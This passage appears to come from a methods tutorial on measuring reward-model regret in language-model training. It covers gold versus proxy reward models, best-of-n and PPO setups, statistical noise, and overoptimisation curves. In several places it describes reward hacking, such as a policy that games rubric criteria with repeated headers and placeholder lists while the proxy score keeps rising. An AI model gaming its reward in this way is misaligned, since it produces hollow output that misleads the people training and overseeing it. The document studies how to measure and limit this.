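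When data is scarce, the proxy's scores are unreliable for whatever its training set didn't cover. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, proxies of all sizes did barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Going over the same data four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas four times as much data helped substantially. It also matters whether comparisons or prompts are scarce. Aouad and colleagues vary the amount of data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each. Their smallest dataset therefore has many comparisons per prompt but covers only two prompts.

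Errors from limited capacity are harder to fix with more data. A very small model may be unable to tell whether a proof is valid, however many proofs it sees, and may rely instead on signs such as length or a confident tone. Such errors favor the same kinds of answers across many prompts, so a policy can learn to exploit them. Consistent errors can also arise when two reward models are trained on preferences from people who value different things. More data of the same kind will not make those models agree.

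We don't yet know whether the kind of error in a proxy matters once we know the amount. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimisation, whether that loss was due to model size or the amount of training data. They found only weak evidence for this. They tested only these two sources of error, with one gold model and one model family, so their results don't show whether a proxy trained on flipped labels behaves like a proxy from a different developer with the same loss.

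### When gold and proxy share a base model

A reward model's scores carry traces of its base model, the language model from which it was built. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) scores every token in a model's vocabulary as a response to a prompt and examines the highest and lowest scorers. Reward models based on Llama and on Gemma, Google's family of open models, systematically favoured different values. The differences persisted in new reward models trained on the same amount of preference data from the same source.

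A gold model with the same base model as the proxy may share some of its errors, and comparing the two won't reveal the errors they share. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) shows this with best-of-n, using one reward model to pick responses and others to score them. Models from the same pretraining run as the first overestimated the true reward of the picked responses, and reward models agreed substantially less when they came from different pretraining runs.

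A toy calculation shows how the choice of gold model can affect regret. Suppose each reward model's score is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts with equal variance: the true quality of the response, an error from the base model, and an error of the reward model's own. Under best-of-n, NDR then equals the correlation between the gold and proxy scores. If gold and proxy have the same base model, they share two of the three parts, so the correlation is 2/3 and the regret is 0.33. If their base models are unrelated, they share only the true quality, and the regret is 0.67. Measured against true quality itself, the same proxy would have a regret of 0.42. The measured regret is therefore too low with the related gold model and too high with the unrelated one, because the proxy's score is lowered for not matching the gold model's errors.

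Wen and colleagues' main design is the most exposed to the first problem because all ten models share a base model and, apart from the flips, training data. Gao and colleagues used one model family throughout and warn that their results might not transfer to real settings because of "substantial correlation between RMs". Aouad and colleagues' gold model and proxies come from different families.

If every proxy is related to the gold model in the same way, the bias affects the size of the regrets more than their order. In a mixed set of proxies, it can also change the order, because proxies more closely related to the gold model have an advantage. Shang and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with a second gold model, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and moved ArmoRM into the set of proxies. Five of the 13 proxies in that set belong to the same series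 as the new gold model.

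## Training the two policies and computing the number

Once the gold and proxy reward models exist, measuring regret takes six steps:

1. Choose an initial policy, a set of training prompts and a set of test prompts.
2. Optimise the initial policy against the gold reward model.
3. Optimise a fresh copy of the initial policy against the proxy, with the same settings.
4. Collect responses to the test prompts from the initial policy and both optimised policies, score all of them with the gold model, and average the scores for each policy.
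5. Subtract the initial policy's average from the other two averages to get two gains.
6. Divide the proxy-trained policy's gain by the gold-trained policy's gain. The result is NDR, and 1 minus NDR is the regret.

The proxy's own scores play no part after step 3.

The test prompts can be the same as the training prompts if the aim is to study optimisation alone. Shang and colleagues mostly measured gains on the training prompts so that failure to generalise to new prompts wouldn't affect the results. The gains on separate test prompts were nearly identical.

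### Best-of-n by hand

With best-of-n, steps 2 and 3 involve no training. The gold model and the proxy each select the response they score highest from the same set. The table below shows an example with two invented prompts and four responses to each. For each prompt, the average of the four gold scores estimates the initial policy's gold score, since the responses are random samples from that policy.

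| Prompt | Gold scores | Average | Gold model picks | Proxy picks | Gold gain | Proxy gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 1.0, −0.5, 0.7 | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −1.00 |

Whether the proxy appears to have helped depends on how the two prompts are combined. Dividing the proxy's average gain, 0.125, by the gold model's, 0.375, gives 0.33. Averaging the two prompts' ratios instead gives −0.23.

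NDR is the ratio of the average gains, so here it is 0.33. Wen and colleagues define it using expected rewards, although their formula leaves the averaging over prompts implicit. Their Bo5 metric, which they describe as a special case of NDR with five responses, averages the ratios for individual prompts, so it can differ from NDR even on the same data.

The average of ratios gives every prompt equal weight, even those where the choice of response hardly matters. Suppose the gold scores for prompt 2 were 0.21, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.17, and the proxy picked the last one. The proxy would lose 0.03 on this prompt instead of 0.10. NDR would rise from 0.33 to 0.48, as it should. But the average of ratios would fall from −0.23 to −1.23, because the ratio for prompt 2 would be −0.03/0.01, or −3. If all four responses had the same gold score, the ratio would be 0/0, which is undefined.

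NDR in effect weights each prompt by how much the gold model gains on it, so if gold scores vary a lot on safety prompts and little on maths prompts, the result will mostly reflect safety. Reporting NDR for each type of prompt makes this visible.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that no proxy can beat the gold model at best-of-n when both choose from the same responses. An NDR above 1 therefore indicates a bug in that setting, though it can be genuine with PPO.

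### Reusing one sample for every n

Researchers usually want the result for many values of n. Drawing a new set of responses for each value would be wasteful, since each set of n responses yields only one pick. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a language model that answers questions by browsing the web, avoids this by drawing one large sample of N responses per prompt and averaging the result over every subset of size n.

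For example, suppose the four responses to prompt 1, listed from the proxy's lowest-ranked to its highest-ranked, have gold scores of −0.5, 0.2, 1.0 and 0.7. Of the six possible pairs, the proxy picks the 0.7 response in three, the 1.0 response in two and the 0.2 response in one. Its expected gold score at n = 2 is (3 × 0.7 + 2 × 1.0 + 0.2)/6, or about 0.72.

Nobody has to list the subsets. If $G_i$ is the gold score of the response that the proxy ranks $i$-th from the bottom, the average over all subsets is

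$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, G_i$$

The fraction is the probability that response $i$ wins. It wins when the other $n-1$ members of the subset all come from the $i-1$ responses below it. To get the result for the gold model, we sort by gold score instead. For prompt 1 this gives:

| n | Gold score, proxy picks | Gold score, gold model picks | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
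| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | undefined |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

For a full test set, one averages the second and third columns over all prompts before computing the gains and their ratio.

The gold model needs to score each of the N responses only once. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this standard practice and notes that testing another reward model requires no further gold labels.

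The formula assumes that no two responses have the same score. With ties, the result depends on the order in which the computer happens to list the responses. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) recommends averaging the weights of tied responses.

The estimate is noisiest when n is close to N, because at n = N it uses only one response per prompt. The gold score for a single prompt can change erratically with n, and only the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, their proxy picked the right answer, a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which had a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked one about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's.

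So far the gold model has given each response one fixed score. Some gold models, such as language models that write out a judgement with some randomness, can give the same response different scores. Shah and Li point out that using the same noisy scores to select a response and to evaluate it overstates how good the response is. If four responses are equally good and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the four scores will be about 1.03 too high on average. In a regret measurement, this inflates the gold model's gain but not the proxy's, because the proxy's choice doesn't depend on the gold model's noise, so the proxy looks worse than it is. Scoring the winning response again and using only the new score for evaluation removes the bias.

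### How far best-of-n moves the policy

The KL divergence formula for best-of-n, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, follows from a short calculation. Rank all the responses the initial policy could give by their reward model score, and describe each by its position $u$ between 0 and 1. A random response is equally likely to be at any position. The best of n tends to be near the top, and its position has probability density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

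$$\text{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step holds because the average of $\log u$ for the best of n responses is $-1/n$. The reward model affects which responses rank highest but not the calculation, so the formula gives the same value for gold and proxy.

The calculation treats the positions as continuous, which requires that no single response be very likely. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. Picking the better one every time gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69, however large n is, while the formula gives 5.9 for n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when $n^2$ times the probability of the likeliest response is far below 1. Long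 answers often meet this condition, but one-word answers don't. An error in the KL divergence affects any graph that plots regret against it, but not NDR, which is calculated without it.

Units can also cause confusion, because Gao and colleagues use natural logarithms and Wen and colleagues use base 2. For n = 1,280, the formula gives 6.2 in natural units, or 8.9 in base 2. Changing only the logarithm in the formula would give 9.3, which is wrong because the other term needs converting too.

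### What best-of-n costs

Best-of-n requires no policy training, but it needs many responses. Wen and colleagues used 2,733 prompts, 1,280 samples per prompt and ten reward models, which they count as 34,982,400 sampled and scored responses. All ten reward models choose from the output of the same initial policy, so about 3.5 million responses would be enough if each reward model scored all of them. The resulting 35 million scores would cover all 90 gold-proxy pairs.

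Strong optimisation is especially compute-intensive because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so each additional unit requires about 2.7 times as many responses. The experiments in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* stopped at n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4. Generating and scoring that many responses for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of computing time on A100 GPUs, even though the policy had only 1.4 billion parameters. Going to n = 60,000, as Gao and colleagues did in one experiment, would take nearly five times as long and reach a KL divergence of 10.

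With PPO and similar algorithms, the compute required depends on the number of training runs. In their main experiment, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, repeating each pairing three times, for a total of 156 runs. Training a gold-trained comparator for each language model three times would have added 12 runs.

### What to hold fixed in PPO

The two PPO runs should differ only in the reward model. The experimenter therefore has to keep the following the same:

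- the initial policy, the training prompts and their order
- the number of training steps and the batch sizes
- the learning rates of the policy and the value function
- the maximum response length and the sampling temperature
- the size of the KL penalty and any rescaling of rewards
- the rule for deciding which saved version of the policy to evaluate

Wen and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for the policy and 10⁻⁵ for the value function, and limited responses to 1,024 tokens.

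Some PPO implementations start the value function as a copy of the reward model, so the two runs begin with different value functions even if all their configuration settings match. If the experimenter then picks the saved version from the proxy run with the highest gold score, regret will look smaller than it would be for a real developer, who has no gold scores.

Tuning the settings separately for each run creates a similar problem. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* does this when it compares ways of combining reward models, choosing for each the KL penalty that gives the best final gold score. That is reasonable for finding out what each method can achieve, but in a regret measurement it would tune the proxy run using knowledge of the true reward. Identical settings can also bias the comparison, since they may suit one reward model better. Repeating the runs with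 a few other learning rates would show whether the result depends on that setting.

The experimenter can't set how far each policy moves from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. How fast a policy moves also varies with the reward model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, most PPO runs stayed below a KL divergence of 150, but some went beyond it. Policies trained on the largest proxies, with 1.3 billion parameters, improved so slowly that the researchers gave them 6,000 steps instead of 3,000.

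When the gold model is much larger than the proxy, a policy may learn more slowly from it. The gold-trained policy will then have achieved less of its potential gain when training stops, and the proxy's measured regret will be too low. Reporting both policies' KL divergence and plotting their gold scores throughout training lets readers spot such cases.

### Reward scale and the KL penalty

Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the reward's scale matters because PPO optimises

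$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made a response 20 times as likely as under the initial policy. The penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3. This is minor if a good response scores 2 points more than an average one, but it cancels the whole advantage if the good response scores only 0.3 points more.

Dividing all of a reward model's scores by four therefore changes the best achievable policy in the same way as multiplying $\beta$ by four. This is why proxy A did badly on NDR in the earlier worked example, even though it ranked every response correctly.

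Training without a penalty avoids the problem. When a penalty is necessary, normalising the rewards in both runs makes the same $\beta$ mean roughly the same thing, but it hides any harm a badly scaled proxy would cause in practice. Whether to normalise depends on whether the developer who will use the reward model would do so.

### Noise in the ratio

Dividing by a small gain magnifies noise. Suppose the proxy-trained policy gains 0.08 and the gold-trained policy 0.10, each with a standard error of 0.05. NDR is 0.8, which sounds like a good proxy. If $P$ and $G$ are the proxy and gold gains, $s_P$ and $s_G$ their standard errors and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors, the standard error of NDR is approximately

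$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sqrt{s_P^2 + \text{NDR}^2\, s_G^2 - 2\rho\, \text{NDR}\, s_P\, s_G}$$

If the errors are independent, the standard error is 10 × 0.05 × √(1 + 0.64), or about 0.6. The usual 95% interval would run from −0.5 to 2.1, so the data would be compatible with both a useless proxy and a perfect one.

Even that interval is too narrow, because the approximation fails when the gold gain is only two standard errors from zero. Fieller's method, a standard technique for ratios, gives an interval from −0.2 to 41. If both gains were ten times as large with the same standard errors, the standard error of NDR would be only 0.06 and the approximation would work well.

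Testing both policies on the same prompts reduces the noise. Some prompts leave more room for improvement than others, so the two gains tend to rise and fall together. If the errors in the two gains have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.30.

One can bootstrap the ratio by drawing a new test set from the original prompts at random with replacement, recomputing both average gains and their ratio, and repeating this a few thousand times. Shah and Li stress the importance of resampling whole prompts. Responses to the same prompt are not independent evidence about how a policy does on other prompts, so the sample size for this purpose in Wen and colleagues' best-of-n experiment is the 2,733 prompts, not the 3.5 million responses.

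Resampling prompts doesn't capture variation in training. PPO involves random sampling at every step, so repeating a run with a different random seed produces a different policy. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that this variation may be large. Their main PPO experiment gave a Spearman correlation of 0.610 between accuracy and NDR. When they varied the KL penalty using the same reward models, the correlation at a penalty of zero was 0.484, although it should have matched the main result. They don't explain the difference, and variation between runs is one possible cause. Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.01 changed the correlation by only 0.017, which is far too small to interpret given the unexplained difference of 0.126.

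The remedy is to do several runs with different seeds, for the gold model as well as the proxy. Three runs are common: Shang and colleagues average over three, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* uses three seeds for its main PPO comparison but one elsewhere, citing low variance. But three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. If the gains from different seeds have a standard deviation of $s$, the 95% interval for their mean is about ±2.5$s$ with three seeds, ±1.2$s$ with five and ±0.7$s$ with ten. As with prompts, one should average the gains over seeds before dividing.

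All proxies tested against one gold model share the same denominator, so an error in the gold-trained policy's gain raises or lowers all their NDRs by the same factor. This doesn't change their order as long as the measured gain is positive, so extra seeds are most useful on the proxy runs if the goal is to rank proxies. If the goal is to measure how large the regret is, or to compare results for different gold models, extra seeds are just as useful on the gold run.

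A study should report the two raw gains with their intervals beside the ratio. In the example above, gains of 0.08 ± 0.10 and 0.10 ± 0.10 would show readers that the ratio of 0.8 is unreliable. When the gold gain's interval includes zero or comes close to it, it is better to omit the ratio and report the difference between the two policies in units of gold reward. Here the difference is 0.02, with a standard error of 0.07 if the errors are independent.

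## How regret changes with the amount of optimisation

A regret figure holds only for one amount of optimisation. Proxy B from the earlier worked example has a regret of 14% with best-of-2 and 67% with best-of-100, although neither reward model has changed. How regret changes with more optimisation depends on which errors the proxy makes.

### How the gold score rises and falls

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score of proxy-optimised policies against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Two formulas fit the gain in gold score, one for best-of-n and one for reinforcement learning (PPO):

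$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and take different values in the two formulas. For best-of-n, $a$ is the initial slope of the gold score, and $b$ determines how soon the score stops rising. The curve is a parabola with a maximum of $a^2/4b$ at $d = a/2b$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives $a/2b$ as the maximum gold score.) The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably doesn't hold near the start of training. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted and extrapolated worse.

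With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and $b$ fell as proxies grew. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fitted proxies of every size, so a larger proxy mainly delayed and softened the decline. More training data also reduced overoptimisation, but the coefficients changed less regularly.

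Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 and found that the formula still predicted the gold score well. The extrapolation is smaller than the sample sizes suggest, since $d$ grows only from 2.4 to 3.2. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

### From gold score to regret

Gao and colleagues don't report results for a policy optimised against the gold model, so their curves show the numerator of NDR but not the denominator. For best-of-n, they could have computed the denominator from the gold scores they already had.

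An invented example shows what the second curve adds. Suppose that, under best-of-n, a proxy has $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the proxy's own score rises by $1.2d$, and selecting with the gold model gains $1.3d$. The factor 1.3 is realistic. If gold scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the gold model's gain stays between about $1.29d$ and $1.35d$ over the range in the table.

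| $d$ | n | Gold-trained gain | Proxy-trained gain | Regret | Rise in proxy score | Proxy-gold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 38% | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 147 | 2.60 | 1.20 | 54% | 2.40 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 3.25 | 1.25 | 62% | 3.00 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 3.90 | 1.20 | 69% | 3.60 | 2.40 |

(With best-of-n, "gold-trained" and "proxy-trained" refer to selection, since nobody trains anything.)

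Regret grows from the start, while the gold score improves until $d = 2.5$. Between $d = 1$ and $d = 2$, the gain from training on the proxy rises by half, but the gain from training on the gold score doubles, so regret rises even though the proxy-trained policy improves. The proxy-trained policies at $d = 2$ and $d = 3$ are equally good, and regret is 15 points higher at $d = 3$ only because training on the gold score would have produced a larger gain there.

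If the gold-trained gain is $c\,d$, regret is a straight line in $d$:

$$1 - \text{NDR} = \left(1 - \frac{a}{c}\right) + \frac{b}{c}\,d$$

In the example this is $0.23 + 0.15d$. The constant 0.23 is the share lost under even the lightest optimisation, and the slope 0.15 is the extra share lost per unit of $d$ to errors that stronger optimisation uncovers. Gao and colleagues link $a$ to ordinary noise in the proxy's scores, and $b$ mostly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. On that reading, their larger proxies would have had flatter regret curves, provided $c$ stayed the same.

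### Rising regret, a widening gap and a falling gold score

Three events can occur as optimisation continues, and researchers sometimes treat one as evidence of another:

- Regret rises when the gold-trained gain grows by a larger percentage than the proxy-trained gain.
- The gold score falls when the proxy-trained gain itself shrinks. This is overoptimisation.
- The proxy-gold gap widens when the policy's proxy score rises faster than its gold score.

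As long as both gains are positive and the gold-trained policy keeps improving, overoptimisation always raises regret. Regret can also rise without overoptimisation, as it does in the table up to $d = 2.5$.

The gap is less closely tied to regret because it involves no comparator. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) considers a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Best-of-n selects the same responses with either, so regret is zero, but the gap equals the constant. Recentring the scores removes this gap, but not one caused by a difference in scale. If a proxy's scores are double the gold scores, the gap keeps growing with n even though regret under best-of-n is still zero.

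The gap can also be zero when regret is not. Suppose the gold score has a standard deviation of 1 and all quantities are normally distributed. A noisy proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise of the same variance. A partial proxy equals one of two independent components that add up to the gold score and have equal variance. With best-of-1,000, selecting by gold score raises the gold score by 3.24, and selecting by either proxy raises it by 2.29, so both proxies have a regret of 29%. The noisy proxy's own score rises by 4.58, which leaves a gap of 2.29. The partial proxy's own score rises by 2.29, so its gap is zero. Regret is 29% for both proxies at every n above 1, while the noisy proxy's gap grows with n.

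Regret and the gap between proxy and gold scores can also change separately in real training runs. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to PPO, the proxy score at a given KL divergence rose but the gold score stayed the same. The penalty therefore widened the gap without changing the shortfall from any fixed comparator at that divergence. They also compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found almost the same gap for both, although the larger policy gained less gold score. Without runs trained on the gold reward, we can't tell whether the larger policy had higher regret or less room to improve.

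### Cases where regret falls

More optimisation can also reduce regret. In the earlier worked example, the initial policy gives the excellent response only 5% of the time, and proxy B wrongly ranks the decent response above the excellent one. Another proxy, C, correctly ranks the excellent response first but wrongly ranks the poor response above the decent one.

| n | Gold score, gold model picks | Gold score, proxy B picks | Gold score, proxy C picks | Regret of B | Regret of C |
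|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.59 | 1.51 | 0.71 | 14% | 149% |
| 10 | 2.80 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 44% | 66% |
| 100 | 3.99 | 2.00 | 3.98 | 67% | 0.4% |

A small sample rarely contains an excellent response, so proxy C's mistake determines most of the picks. A large sample almost always contains one, and the mistake stops mattering. Proxy B's regret instead rises towards two thirds as the sample grows, but a test for overoptimisation would not detect this because proxy B's gold score never falls. Proxy B would rank above proxy C in a benchmark run at n = 10, but a developer who then used it at n = 100 would get about half the gold score that proxy C would have given.

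The gold score with proxy C starts at 1.00, drops to 0.71 at n = 2 and then recovers. This fall and recovery is one of four shapes that *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists from work by Khalaf and colleagues on optimisation without training. The others are steady improvement, steady decline, and a rise followed by a fall.

*Fidelity Regret* (2026) found that regret rose against one reference and fell against another in a single experiment. In this study of simulators, language models proposed designs, and a score that takes little compute selected among them. The researchers then evaluated the same selections against both references. As optimisation increased, observed regret rose from 0.558 to 0.674 against the first reference and fell from 0.313 to 0.199 against the second. Both figures moved towards the score's regret as previously calculated by enumerating the designs,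 which was 0.771 against the first reference and zero against the second. Since the designs were the same, only the choice of reference can explain the difference in direction.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) proves an upper bound on the regret of best-of-n relative to an optimal policy. The bound grows with the reward model's largest error on any response, because best-of-n may select that response when n is large enough. A low average error therefore does little to limit regret at large n.

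### How much optimisation the data can support

A proxy trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimisation. Aouad and colleagues derive how much more in a simplified model where the gold rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A developer has $M$ comparisons and a KL budget $K$, and any given response is relevant to a prompt with probability $p$. Whatever method the developer uses, the gain in gold reward is at most

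$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof combines two limits, one of which comes from the KL budget. The initial policy chooses its response independently of the rewards, so the reward of that response follows the normal distribution. The smallest KL divergence that can raise the mean of a normal distribution by $\delta$ is $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$. A KL budget of $K$ therefore allows a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

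The other limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one that wasn't compared earns only the average reward. The best anyone can do is choose the response with the highest reward among the $2pM$ relevant ones. The highest of $m$ normal draws averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean.

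Aouad and colleagues also show that, when the budget and the data are both large, a developer can achieve at least about 71% of the bound by comparing every pair within a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which reveals their full order. With Bradley-Terry label noise, the same form holds but requires more data.

To test the part of the law that concerns data, Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons for each proxy size and type of label. They measured gold scores on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded each proxy's highest average gain over all values of n. $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variance in these peaks with noiseless labels, and about 95% to 96% with noisy labels. Replacing best-of-n with a softer reweighting of the same responses gave similar results.

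These fits are strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with noiseless labels, $\log M$ fitted almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992, while $\sqrt{M}$ reached only 0.803. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better. Tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The fits use only the peak of each curve, so they don't test how $K$ and $M$ combine.

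Aouad and colleagues don't compare the proxies with selection by the gold model, but their bound has a consequence for regret. Suppose that a gold-trained policy achieves the full $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, since with correct scores only the KL budget limits it. Writing $L$ for $\log(1 + 2pM)$, the regret of any proxy-trained policy with the same budget is then at least

$$1 - \sqrt{L/K} \quad \text{if } K > L$$

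If the KL budget $K$ is below $L$, the bound allows a regret of zero. For example, 1,000 relevant responses ($2pM = 1{,}000$) give $L = 6.9$, so regret can be zero under the bound with a budget of 5, but is at least 41% with a budget of 20. At a budget of 20, ten times as much data lowers this minimum to 32%, and a hundred times as much lowers it to 24%. To double the budget without raising the minimum, a developer would have to double $L$, which takes about a million relevant responses instead of 1,000.

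Actual regret will usually be higher, because the calculation assumes the best possible use of the data. This assumption is also why the model has no overoptimisation. Once $K$ exceeds $L$, further optimisation against the ideal proxy neither raises nor lowers the gold score. The score can therefore fall only if the proxy is wrongly inferred from its data, as real proxies are.

### A widening gap without a comparator

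The gap is often the only one of these quantities that researchers can afford to track alongside the gold score. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which a language model grades each response against a list of criteria, such as whether a medical answer mentions a key symptom. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. GPT-4o mini was the training judge, so it was the proxy. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much, was the gold judge and was used only to evaluate the policy every 20 steps.

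An 8-billion-parameter policy trained on medical prompts at first improved on a separate medical benchmark, according to both judges. Its gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Late in training, the responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which met the structural criteria without adding much content.

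Yang and colleagues rely on the two curves diverging and don't interpret the size of the gap. A judge that is always 20 points too generous would create a gap, but it couldn't make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises. However, the gold judge can make mistakes too, and its errors might change with the policy's style. Most of the results also come from single training runs.

The experiment shows overoptimisation, but regret can't be calculated from it because no policy was trained on the gold judge's scores. Suppose the medical policy had started at 20%. Regret at the peak would have been 7% if training on the gold judge could have raised the policy to 32%, and 63% if it could have raised it to 50%. The paper's curves would look the same in both cases.

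In one case from the study, the gap and regret rank two policies differently. Yang and colleagues tested a remedy that ignores a random part of the criteria at each step. For a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on the medical benchmark, ignoring about 30% of the criteria raised the late gold score from 16.3% to 18.0%, which means lower regret when both policies are measured against the same comparator. But the gap also grew slightly, from 50.0 to 50.7 points, so judging by the gap alone would have favoured the policy with the lower gold score. Both differences are small enough to be noise.

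### Which point or curve to report

It is most informative to plot the gold scores of the gold-trained and proxy-trained policies on the same axes, with regret below them. This shows whether regret rises because the proxy-trained policy gets worse or because the gold-trained policy gets better. The regret curve should start where the gold-trained gain is clearly above zero. For PPO, one can evaluate checkpoints of both policies at regular intervals and state whether they are matched by training step or by KL divergence.

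A report with room for only one number should give the regret at the amount of optimisation developers will use, and state that amount. A figure from early in training can miss differences that emerge later. In Yang and colleagues' science runs with the 8-billion-parameter policy, leaving out about half the criteria raised the peak gold score by only 2.3 points, but raised the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 by 7 points.

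Comparing each policy at its own best point is riskier. In the invented example, the proxy-trained gain peaks at a value of 1.25, but the gold-trained gain keeps growing, so its best point is wherever the experiment stops. The same proxy therefore has a regret of 68% if the experiment stops at $d = 3$ and 76% if it stops at $d = 4$.

Condensing the whole curve into one number also has problems. Karwowski and colleagues define a metric that multiplies the area between the true-trained and proxy-trained curves before the proxy-trained peak by the area between them after it. They designed it to detect drops in true reward. It would be a poor measure of regret because it is zero whenever the curves coincide on either side of the peak, even if they are far apart on the other, and it ignores which curve is higher. An average of regret over a stated range is easier to interpret, but it would still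 not show that the curves for proxies B and C cross. When curves cross, researchers should report where, because the choice of reward model changes there.

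## Comparing regret across training methods

A developer who finds that one training method has lower regret than another may conclude that it is the better or safer method. This doesn't follow, because regret compares each method only with itself. Suppose two methods start from the same initial policy and train on the same proxy:

| Method | Gain of gold-trained policy | Gain of proxy-trained policy | Regret |
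|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.4 | 30% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.45 | 10% |

Method B has a third of method A's regret, but its policy gains less than a third as much gold reward. Training on the proxy reduces method B's gold reward only slightly because the method achieves little even with correct scores.

The table also doesn't show which method is safer if "safer" means less prone to exploit the proxy's errors. Method A may find more errors only because it optimises harder. One way to check is to stop both of method A's runs at the step where the gold-trained policy has gained 0.5. If the proxy-trained policy has gained 0.48 by then, method A's regret is 4%, lower than method B's. Average gold reward doesn't show how the loss is spread across prompts either. Method B's loss of 0.05 could be 0.05 on every prompt, or 5 points on one prompt in a hundred.

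### Splitting the shortfall

A fair comparison needs one reference policy for both methods. Suppose the best policy that anyone has trained on the gold reward gains 2.2. Measured against that policy, each method's total shortfall splits into the same two parts as the earlier shortfall from the optimum:

$$R - P = (R - G) + (G - P)$$

Here $R$ is the reference gain, $G$ is the gain of the method's gold-trained policy, and $P$ is the gain of its proxy-trained policy. The first part, $R - G$, is the method loss, which remains even when the scores are correct. The second part, $G - P$, is the proxy cost, which can be negative. Dividing the proxy cost by $G$ gives the regret.

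| Method | Method loss | Proxy cost | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B | 1.7 | 0.05 | 1.75 |

The choice of reference doesn't change the difference between the two methods' total shortfalls. With a reference gain of 3.0, both method losses would rise by 0.8, but the total shortfalls would still differ by 0.95, which is the difference between the proxy-trained gains, 1.4 and 0.45. Finding out which method produces the better policy therefore doesn't require any gold-trained runs.

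The gold-trained runs show what to improve. A perfect reward model would raise method A's gain by 0.6 but method B's by only 0.05, so a developer committed to method B should work on the training procedure. In terms of shares, the part of the reference gain that a method achieves is the product of two ratios:

$$\frac{P}{R} = \frac{G}{R} \times \frac{P}{G}$$

The product is 0.91 × 0.70 = 0.64 for method A and 0.23 × 0.90 = 0.20 for method B. The second factor in each product is the NDR, so comparing the methods by regret ignores the first factor.

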